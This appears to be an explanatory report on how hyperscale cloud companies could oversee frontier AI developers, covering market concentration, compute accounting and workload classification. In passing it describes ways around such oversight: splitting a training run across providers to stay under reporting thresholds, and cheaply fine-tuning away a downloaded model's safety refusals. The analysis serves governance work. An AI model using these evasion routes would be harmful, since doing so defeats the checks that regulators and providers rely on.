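# Cloud providers as AI safety actors: the role of hyperscale cloud companies in setting AI security norms

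## Cloud companies and where they sit in the making and use of AI

Cloud computing is the renting of computing power, storage and software over the internet. The provider buys, houses and maintains the machines, and the customer pays for what it uses or reserves. Three American companies receive most of the revenue: Amazon through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft through Azure, and Google through Google Cloud. Much of the AI industry uses their machines. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent most of the hardware they use to build and run their models from these three companies and a few others. People who worry about the risks of AI have become interested in cloud companies because they could in principle require AI developers to adopt security measures, or refuse to serve them.

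Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* describes data centres as giant warehouses of servers that draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity and need millions of gallons of cooling water a day. Few firms can afford to build many of them, and customers find it costly to switch providers, so the cloud industry tends towards a few large sellers. The largest are called hyperscalers.

### What AI developers do with the machines

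An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with the user's input. Training means finding good values for the weights. The developer starts with random weights and has the model guess the next word in a passage of text. Software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. For a frontier model, one about as capable as the best in existence, this process covers trillions of words and takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline some requests.

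Training an AI model produces a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid for the training, and can usually stop it from refusing harmful requests with some extra training.

Running the finished model is called inference. The chips calculate an answer to each request piece by piece, without changing the model's weights. One answer costs little, but OpenAI serves around a billion people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cloud company that hosts a frontier developer therefore hosts a mix of jobs, called workloads, and the big training run may be a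 fairly small part of them.

### Three things a customer can rent

Cloud companies sell AI computing in layers. Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, separates these into infrastructure, platform and "AI as a service", which differ mostly in who runs what.

At the lowest level of service, a customer rents servers full of AI processors, with storage and a fast network between them. The provider looks after the building, power and hardware, and keeps customers' machines separate. The customer installs its own software, brings its own data and decides what to run. Frontier developers mainly rent this way because they want control over every detail of training.

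On a managed platform, such as Amazon's SageMaker, the provider also maintains the operating system and the machine-learning tools, and restarts a job when a machine fails. This would suit, for example, a hospital group that wants to train a model on its own scans without employing people to maintain a cluster of servers.

A customer of a model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, sends requests to a model already on the provider's machines and typically pays by the amount of text. The model may be the cloud company's own, another developer's, or an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The cloud company runs everything from the building to the software that receives the requests, so the customer never deals with chips.

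Providers therefore have more control, and customers less, at higher layers. Luitse goes further and argues that by joining the layers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google draw other firms' AI work into their own systems and so gain power over how it is done. Luitse's evidence is product pages, company blogs and press releases from January 2017 to April 2021. These are good evidence of what the three companies were building, but weaker evidence of how much the companies can dictate, because, as Luitse acknowledges, the terms that matter are probably hidden in contracts.

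### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and developers that own data centres

Analysts do not quite agree on which companies count as hyperscalers. Epoch AI counts five in the United States: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes Meta as a firm that keeps its chips for its own use and the other four as major cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the most relevant to what a provider can ask of its customers, with Oracle some way behind.

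Neoclouds are newer than hyperscalers and mostly rent out AI chips, while a hyperscaler also sells databases, email hosting and hundreds of other services. Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025) names CoreWeave as the leading neocloud. Others include Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale, which all appear in a July 2026 ranking by the research firm Gartner, as reported in Haranas's *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner’s Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, so an Azure customer's work may run on chips that Microsoft doesn't own.

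A few developers have their own data centres. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to parent companies with very large fleets of them. Until SpaceX bought it, Elon Musk's xAI was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of the computing power it used. SpaceX has since become a compute provider as well, renting some of that capacity to other firms, including Anthropic and Google.

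Anthropic wants to depend less on its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which the company arranges data centres for itself, though outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites. Anthropic will lease the computing power from these partners for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

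### How large the largest are

AWS, Microsoft and Google together held 61% of the cloud infrastructure market by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. AWS had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share had barely changed in a year, although Google gained three points and AWS lost three. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier.

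Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI converts different chips into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, by comparing their top speeds at a simple kind of arithmetic. Google's chips are equivalent to around five million H100s. These figures are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and a chip's top speed is only a rough guide to its performance in practice.

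The two measures differ because Synergy counts what customers pay for all cloud services, including those that run websites and payroll systems, while Epoch AI counts AI chips, including those that companies use only for their own work. Google ranks third in revenue but first in chips because it uses so many for its Gemini models, search engine and advertising. Meta has a great many chips but is not among the cloud leaders, whereas Anthropic has 2% of the cloud market and hardly any hardware.

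Ownership is the more relevant of the two for judging who could set conditions on AI work, but the 71% figure is too high for this purpose. It includes Meta's chips and the chips that Google runs for itself. No customers rent these chips, and a company setting conditions for itself is in a very different position from one setting them for a customer.

Frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI chips either. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers in the table below add up to about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If Google's five million were a quarter of the world total, the five developers' share was roughly 30%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reaches the same broad conclusion, and adds that the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

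### Who rents from whom

| Developer | Main sources of computing power in 2026 | Estimated use, end of 2025 (millions of H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon; TensorWave under a new deal | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own fleet; Google also rents from SpaceX | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX; Anthropic Direct to come | 1.19 |
| Meta | Its own fleet; also rents from Google and CoreWeave | 1.00 |
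| SpaceX (xAI) | Its own fleet, part of which it rents out | 0.62 |

The estimates of use are loose, especially for developers inside larger companies. Google DeepMind's true figure could lie anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic each buy computing power from several providers, and both have been adding more. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that OpenAI will take 457 megawatts of capacity over six years from TensorWave, a provider little known outside the industry. That is nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 megawatts that OpenAI's entire fleet drew at the end of 2025. Anthropic has arranged access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029. It has also written software that spreads its workloads over four families of chips at several clouds, partly to avoid depending too heavily on any one supplier. These arrangements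 would make it easier for either company to move its work elsewhere if a provider imposed unwelcome conditions.

Moving would be expensive, however, because Anthropic owes Google and Amazon money whether or not it uses their machines. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036.

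### Landlord, shop, shareholder and rival

Cloud companies rent computing power to Anthropic and also sell its models. Many of Anthropic's customers buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. In 2023 these sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but between January and September 2026 their share was about 44%. Amazon and Google are also part-owners, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the company when it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, and both sell their own models, Nova and Gemini, which compete with Claude. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

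Amazon also has ties to OpenAI, which announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon and a strategic partnership with the company in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

Microsoft's oldest tie of this sort, with OpenAI, has loosened. Under terms the two companies published in April 2026, in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* and on Microsoft's site, Microsoft remains a major shareholder and OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products normally appear on Azure first. But OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also develops models and bought shares in Anthropic at the time of the stock market listing.

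A 14% stake in Anthropic does not give a business partner a say in how the company guards its models. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold a class of stock with no vote, except where the law requires one. A company that the co-founders organised holds 50.1% of the general voting power, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. If Amazon or Google wants Anthropic to adopt a security measure, its leverage has to come from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic or selling Anthropic's models on its cloud platform.

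A cloud company that used that leverage to cut off Anthropic would give up a fee on every sale and damage an investment worth well over $100 billion. It would also weaken a competitor, so observers could reasonably question its motives. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers might serve their own computing needs first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. Competition authorities have also examined these commercial ties.

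### Norms, standards and rules; security and safety

When people say that cloud companies "set norms" for AI, they may mean norms, standards or rules. A norm, strictly, is a practice that people in a trade expect of one another. For example, customers expect a large cloud company to publish an account of what went wrong after a serious outage, and would think less of one that didn't. A standard is a written specification that an auditor can check. The usual example in the cloud is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Providers pay outside auditors to certify that they meet it. A rule is legally binding. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, a cloud company that holds personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay, and authorities can fine it if it doesn't.

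The categories overlap. When large buyers refuse to deal with uncertified providers, a standard has much of the force of law, even though no legislature has enacted it.

AI security means protecting models and the systems around them from threats such as a thief copying model weights or an intruder adding doctored examples to the training data. AI safety means preventing harm that a model does or that people do with it. For example, a model with access to a company's files might delete the wrong ones while carrying out a task, or a user might get help with making a poison. Security failures can lead to safety failures, since someone who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals. But a model can also give a paying customer dangerous instructions without any security failure.

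Cloud companies have more experience keeping intruders out of servers than catching dangerous requests to AI models. They have been securing servers since AWS launched in 2006. Catching dangerous requests requires examining what customers ask the model, but cloud companies have spent much of the time since 2006 assuring customers that their data is private.

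## The argument for overseeing AI through cloud companies

Governments that want to regulate frontier AI mostly depend on developers to report their own activities. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes this as a weakness because developers have growing reasons to leave things out. It proposes that cloud companies check on developers, who do much of their work on the cloud companies' machines. Governments would set most of the rules, but a cloud company could also write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them.

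Either way, the argument has six premises:

1. Frontier AI needs very large amounts of computing power.
2. Only a few firms can supply it.
3. Those firms can tell the relevant workloads from everything else their customers run.
4. They can withhold service.
5. A customer who loses service cannot easily go elsewhere.
6. The firms will use this power well.

If any of the first five premises is false, providers have less power over developers than the argument assumes. If only the last is false, they have that power but perhaps shouldn't. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) expresses doubts about the last premise. It favors having regulators decide who gets large amounts of computing power and cloud companies carry out the decision, because a company that makes money by renting out chips will tend to rent them too freely.

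Whether providers can recognise the relevant work and cut it off is mostly a technical question. The premises about scale, concentration and alternatives are about a market that has changed a great deal since 2024, when both papers came out.

### Why computing power is easier to control than data or ideas

An AI developer needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

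A large AI cluster is detectable because it takes up space and electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that AWS announced in 2023 draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A company that builds on this scale needs permits and a large grid connection, and the building is usually visible in satellite images. But an observer who finds the building still doesn't know what is running inside, and most large data centres do ordinary computing. The cloud company at least knows which customer is using which machines.

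Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Only one customer can use a given chip's capacity at a time. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset once it is public. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power can be quantified, unlike the talent of a research team, because chips have known speeds. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use gives the most computation a customer could have done. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and might reach 30% of that speed in a real training run. At this rate,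 100,000 H100s would need about 39 days to reach the threshold.

Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, a concentrated supply chain. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Cloud computing is a less extreme bottleneck further down the same chain.

A finished model gives a regulator hardly any of these advantages, since one copy can run on a fairly small number of chips almost anywhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that rules on the use of AI are not enough for the most severe risks, and that someone also has to track training, when the developer still needs a very large cluster.

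### What a provider could do

Heim and colleagues divide the possible work of a provider into four capacities, and rate how feasible each was with the technology of 2024.

| Capacity | Example | Feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Helping to keep thieves from copying model weights | Feasible against low-end threats, in a supporting role |
| Record keeping | Keeping usage records so that investigators can trace a harmful model to a customer | Highly feasible |
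| Verifying | Checking that a customer who reports training several small models is not training one large one | Likely feasible for identities and types of large workload; feasible for the amount of computing; not possible for details such as training data without seeing the customer's code or data |
| Enforcing | Refusing chips for a very large training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government | Highly feasible for a whole account; not possible for a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data |

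Record keeping and closing accounts get the best ratings because providers already do both. They need to know who used which machines, and for how long, to bill customers. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most of these records private and hand them over when the law requires it. Verification takes more effort because the provider has to compare a customer's reports with what the machines are doing. It could do this continuously for the riskiest work and spot-check the rest.

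The "feasible" rating for security is only partly reassuring. Heim and colleagues think ordinary cloud security, with some investment by the customer, will probably stop opportunistic attackers. They don't think it will stop expert attackers with money and patience, who are the most likely to want a frontier model's weights.

Providers also could not always enforce rules on their own. One example in the paper is a provider disabling an AI system that is spreading like a computer worm, but the paper rates providers as unable to identify such a model without looking at the customer's code or data. If someone else raised the alarm, the provider could close the customer's whole account or take milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips while it investigated.

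These ratings apply to customers who rent chips and run their own software. Heim and colleagues leave model services out of their definition of compute provision. A company that runs a model service operates the model itself, so it can in principle refuse individual requests.

### Banks, airlines and cloud companies

A regulatory intermediary is a private firm that helps a government apply rules to others. Banks are the usual example. International standards against money laundering and terrorist financing require them to verify who their customers are, keep records and act against illicit payments. Airlines similarly have to maintain security plans, keep records on passengers, check identities and refuse to let some people board. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to do much the same for AI. Providers already have some duties of this kind, such as reporting child sexual abuse material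 that they detect on their systems.

The comparison with banks works well for large-scale rental of computing power. There are far fewer cloud providers able to host frontier AI than there are banks, so a regulator would supervise fewer firms, and those firms would only have to examine a handful of very large customers closely.

The small number of customers is also a problem, because Amazon would certainly notice losing Anthropic, while a bank can drop a suspicious customer with little effect on its business.

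Banks and airlines also know roughly what they are looking for. The law defines money laundering, and airlines work from lists of forbidden objects and people. But there is no settled definition of a training run that a cloud provider should stop. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority in American law to make providers stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might later misuse. They also found that existing powers didn't cover domestic customers at all.

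International cooperation may also be harder on AI than on terrorist financing. Most governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, and they coordinate their rules through the Financial Action Task Force. Governments disagree much more about the risks of AI. Heim and colleagues expect that some governments might offer lax rules to attract data centres, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

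And very few airline passengers own an airline, whereas some of the leading AI developers own enormous data centres.

### Does frontier AI still need so much computing power?

In 2024 the main evidence for the first premise was that the computing power used to train notable models had doubled about every six months and grown 350 million-fold in 13 years. Researchers had also found that a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly and predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. Sastry and colleagues note that these scaling laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

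The leading developers have kept buying more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

Algorithms and chips keep improving, so each level of ability gets cheaper to reach, which could weaken oversight through cloud companies. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that the most capable models will still come from a few firms, provided that extra computing power continues to improve models. Those firms would use the savings to build something better, and a regulator could still reach them through their computing power.

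I would expect no reader to quarrel with this as a description of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The argument for overseeing AI through cloud companies is weaker for developers behind the frontier. If the danger lies in a particular ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, a model with that ability is nearly as dangerous after better models exist. Cloud providers might control who trains the first such model, but they would have less control over who trains later ones.

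Chinese developers are a good test of the first premise because they have had less computing power. According to Epoch AI, all Chinese companies together owned the equivalent of roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which is fewer than OpenAI alone was using. Yet Epoch AI judges that models like DeepSeek's are not too far behind the leaders in quality. The first premise is therefore true for developers trying to stay in the lead, but getting close takes much less computing power, though still far more than a university or a small company could afford.

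### Could a developer go elsewhere?

The second premise, that few firms can supply frontier developers, has held up by most measures. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the same combined share of the cloud market as in the third quarter of 2023, although the market has more than doubled since then, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

For a developer that has lost a supplier, market shares matter less than whether anyone else has a large block of chips to rent. In the spring of 2026, for example, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic was using a few months earlier. xAI is a direct competitor, and Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $15 billion a year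 for the whole arrangement.

Suppose Amazon had cut Anthropic off at the end of 2025. Anthropic would have lost Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which had the equivalent of around 500,000 H100s, or about 40% of Anthropic's total computing power. It was also renting more from Amazon elsewhere. Even all of Colossus 1 would have replaced only part of what it lost. Computing power was also scarce, with the price of an hour on an AI chip rising by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic would probably have had to cut back its research, its service to customers or both for many months, but it would not have gone out of business for lack of chips.

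Long contracts also tie developers to their suppliers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that these could badly squeeze the company's margins if demand slows. A developer with such contracts is unlikely to leave over a modest security requirement, since it would have to pay for the machines anyway. The contracts help a provider less if it threatens to cut off service entirely. If Google stopped serving Anthropic, Anthropic would presumably stop paying Google and could spend the money elsewhere.

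A single provider therefore has considerable leverage over a period of months, but less over several years. But the alternatives may not last. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newer cloud companies will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

The premise is stronger if a government imposes the same condition on every provider in its territory. Heim and colleagues worry that developers would move to countries with weaker rules. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so the largest developers would struggle for now to find enough chips abroad to escape an American rule. But India, Japan and the United Kingdom are among the countries looking to build up their own capacity.

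A developer might also stay with its providers but split a training run among them, so that none sees a job large enough to report. Money launderers break up large deposits in a similar way, a practice known as structuring. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models takes about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the reporting threshold were set just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one, and few providers have enough chips.

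This reply depends on governments raising the threshold, or the providers' attention, as the frontier advances. The old American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is now small for the leading developers. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed that many operations in a little over two days. Renting from several providers is also normal now, so it is no longer grounds for suspicion. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information about large customers while protecting privacy, but they acknowledge that this could raise antitrust problems.

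### Developers that supply themselves

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX mostly use chips that belong to their own companies, so Amazon's terms of service, for example, have no effect on how Google trains Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that these three developers accounted for about half of the computing power that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025.

Heim and colleagues anticipate this. They define a compute provider broadly enough to include a firm that supplies only itself, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. They recognise that such a firm would have a strong incentive to hide its own violations, so they suggest protecting whistleblowers, having the regulator inspect the firm directly, and adopting rules like those for corporations that own banks.

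These measures might work, but they amount to regulating the developer directly. Cloud companies originally appealed as overseers because they were separate from the developer and had their own records to check against the developer's account. Inspectors could still usefully count the chips and computing hours at Meta, but a norm that cloud companies adopt voluntarily for their customers would not cover Meta's own data centres. This gap could widen as Anthropic arranges more data centres for itself.

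Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have a conflict of interest, because they rent computing power to AI developers while training competing models. Google might demand expensive security from Anthropic but apply looser standards to its own Gemini models. Or it might ask too little of Anthropic, because it owns part of the company. Heim and colleagues propose that governments require providers to deal with customers at arm's length, and perhaps use antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. They also mention licensing the providers.

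Since the paper was published, OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft, which weakens one of the partnerships it identified as a concern. But Amazon and Microsoft each now have financial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. More providers have a stake in their customers' success than in 2024, which strengthens the case for outside supervision.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it without permission from the developer or a hyperscaler. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used $200 and a single chip to train away the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had published. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

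Sastry and colleagues argue that large-scale use of AI still takes a lot of hardware. A person can run one copy of a model cheaply, but a service with millions of users, or a campaign that runs thousands of copies at once, needs a data centre. Cloud providers could find out which customers have that much capacity. Sastry and colleagues concede that providers can't oversee small deployments this way, and that these need other policies.

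This concession matters more now that the best downloadable models are only a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI thinks demand for them may also be surging. A cloud company can leave a dangerous model out of its own model service, but it can't easily stop a customer from installing the same model on a few rented chips, because it would have to look at the customer's files to detect it.

Control over training therefore gives society more time to prepare, currently a few months, which can still be useful. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the computing power that governments can control to protect society from computing power outside their control. For instance, if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer could help others repair them before a downloadable model catches up. Whether a few months is long enough depends on the danger, since software companies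 can issue a repair in days but a new vaccine takes much longer.

### Harm that needs little computing power

Some models might be dangerous without being large. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as models like GPT-4. AlphaFold 2 is a valuable scientific tool, but Sastry and colleagues are concerned that a successor trained on biological data could help someone identify new pathogens and might take very little computing power to use.

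A hundred H100s could do 10²³ operations in about 39 days, which would cost around $500,000 at the price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues use. Many firms could supply a hundred chips, and a well-funded group could buy its own, so the premises about scale, concentration and alternatives all fail in this case.

To address this, Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a provider can't tell biological sequences from other data without looking at what the customer has stored, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. It would have to take the customer's word or examine every job above that threshold. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have finished a job of that size in about three minutes.

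## What a cloud provider can see of its customers' AI work

The third premise of the argument for overseeing AI through cloud companies is that they can identify the relevant workloads. A cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer normally can't read the developer's code or data, but it knows how many chips the developer uses and for how long, how much electricity they draw, and how much traffic passes between them. These measurements are probably good enough to recognise a very large training run, at least if the customer isn't hiding it, but they reveal almost nothing about what the model is learning.

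### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sort the data a provider might use into five layers, drawing on privacy policies and on six interviews with providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
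| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Chip readings | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Unclear |

The billing layer is the most trustworthy because even a customer who gives a false name can't use 10,000 chips while paying for 1,000. Providers collect data from the cluster layer to keep their machines working, and often use chip readings to help customers' jobs run better.

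Chip readings are harder to get when a customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which the customer controls all the software. The provider still runs the network and supplies the power, so it can measure both.

Cloud providers deliberately limit their own access to customers' code and data. They look at it only with permission, or when they must do so to keep the machines running or obey the law. Heim and colleagues think giving providers direct access would be unacceptable. A bank, for example, would be unlikely to rent servers from a company whose staff could browse its files. Model services are different because prompts pass through the provider's own software.

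This data can help a cloud provider notice an unknown customer who rents 20,000 chips, or check what a well-known developer says about a particular training run. It is less useful for identifying the well-known developers, since Amazon knows without it that Anthropic trains frontier models.

### How to classify a workload

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running without looking inside it. The provider first has to separate AI from other work that uses the same chips, such as graphics and scientific simulations. Then it has to separate large training runs from inference, small experiments and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The process that Heim and colleagues suggest goes roughly like this:

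1. The provider lists the hardware setups it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. There may be only a few.
2. It runs or simulates jobs of known types on each setup, and records the power use, network traffic and chip readings.
3. It looks for patterns that separate the types. It can set cut-offs by hand or train a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled examples to sort new ones.
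4. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants one of these setups, and asks what the customer will run.
5. It applies the classifier to the customer's job and follows up if the result doesn't match the customer's answer, or if the classifier is unsure.

The first step does much of the work, since hardly any customers rent tens of thousands of connected chips.

The later steps rely on physical differences between training and inference. In a large training run, each chip processes its share of the data and then exchanges results with the others before the next round. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive whenever users send them.

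The difference also shows over longer periods. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a training run typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, although a facility's power use can drop towards 20–25% of the maximum within seconds and recover just as fast. Heim and colleagues write that a training run exchanges little traffic with the outside internet. A service that answers users' questions needs some of this traffic to receive the questions and send replies.

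Numerical precision is a less helpful sign of whether a customer is training a model or running inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some developers already train large models with low-precision numbers, so low precision doesn't rule out training. A better sign would be whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, as they do in training but not in inference. Providers had no way to observe this in 2024, and *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that developing a method could take up to three years.

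### The 95% result

Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on data from the MIT SuperCloud, a research computing cluster. This result is encouraging, but the classifier's task was different from the one a cloud provider would face.

For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues ran 3,430 training jobs on the cluster and labelled them by hand. The jobs used ten well-known neural networks, which the researchers divided into 26 classes. For each chip they recorded seven readings, including temperature, memory use and power. The challenge was to name the network from the readings alone. One of their classifiers was right 93% of the time, given a minute of data from the middle of each job. Results were mostly worse with the first minute, possibly because every job starts by loading data.

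In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) reached 95% accuracy by summarising the whole job instead of sampling a minute of it. They divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows and gave the classifier the average, or the amount of variation, in each.

The classifier could tell apart different kinds of neural network, but it was not tested on distinguishing training from inference, because all the jobs were training jobs.

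Heim and colleagues also caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and on few types of hardware. The MIT cluster had 448 Nvidia V100s, two generations older than the H100, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips at once.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Many jobs used several chips, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have split their 19,481 recordings into training and test sets by chip rather than by job. If so, some test recordings came from jobs that the classifier had already been trained on, using recordings from other chips.

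### Why most flags would be wrong

Even if the 95% accuracy carried over, it would be a poor basis for reporting customers to a regulator, because reportable jobs are rare. If a provider hosted 10,000 large jobs, 10 of them reportable, a classifier that was right 95% of the time on each kind would flag about 500 jobs that weren't reportable and 9 or 10 that were.

- Of the 10 reportable jobs, it flags 9.5 on average.
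- Of the other 9,990 jobs, it wrongly flags 5%, or about 500.

Only 9.5 of the 509 flags, about 2%, are correct. If the provider passed on every flag, the regulator would receive more than 50 false alarms for each correct flag.

The classifier could still be useful as a first pass, since it cuts 10,000 jobs to 509 and rarely misses a reportable one. But the provider would do better to start with its billing records. Suppose they show that only 40 jobs used enough chips for long enough to be reportable, and that these include all 10 reportable jobs. The classifier would then flag, on average, 9.5 jobs correctly and 1.5 wrongly, so about 86% of its flags would be right. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the classifier might make more mistakes on the 40 largest jobs, which probably resemble one another more than jobs in general do.

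### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has done. The basic formula is:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Take the old American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and suppose a customer rents H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 34% utilisation, each chip does:

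989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.615 × 10²¹ operations

To reach the threshold, the customer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (2.615 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000 chips

A footnote in Heim and colleagues' paper gives around 60,000 H100s for the same threshold, period and utilisation. It doesn't state a peak speed, but we can work backwards:

10²⁶ ÷ (60,000 × 0.34 × 7,776,000) ≈ 630 trillion operations a second

This is well below the H100's 989 trillion. At the higher speed, 60,000 chips would cross the threshold in about 57 days. A provider that used the footnote as its cut-off would miss a customer who rented 40,000 chips for 90 days and did slightly more than 10²⁶ operations.

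The answer also depends on the number format. The figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A customer who trained entirely in 8-bit could reach the threshold with about 19,000 chips at the same utilisation.

Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold for hardware, which required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and fast enough networking. Reaching that speed took about 100,000 H100s, so a company could complete a reportable training run on a cluster of 38,000 without having to report the cluster itself.

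A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has done from billing records alone, by assuming what share of the chips' capacity was used, or it can replace that assumption with measurements. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they carry out. Memory traffic and power use are rougher guides, partly because power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

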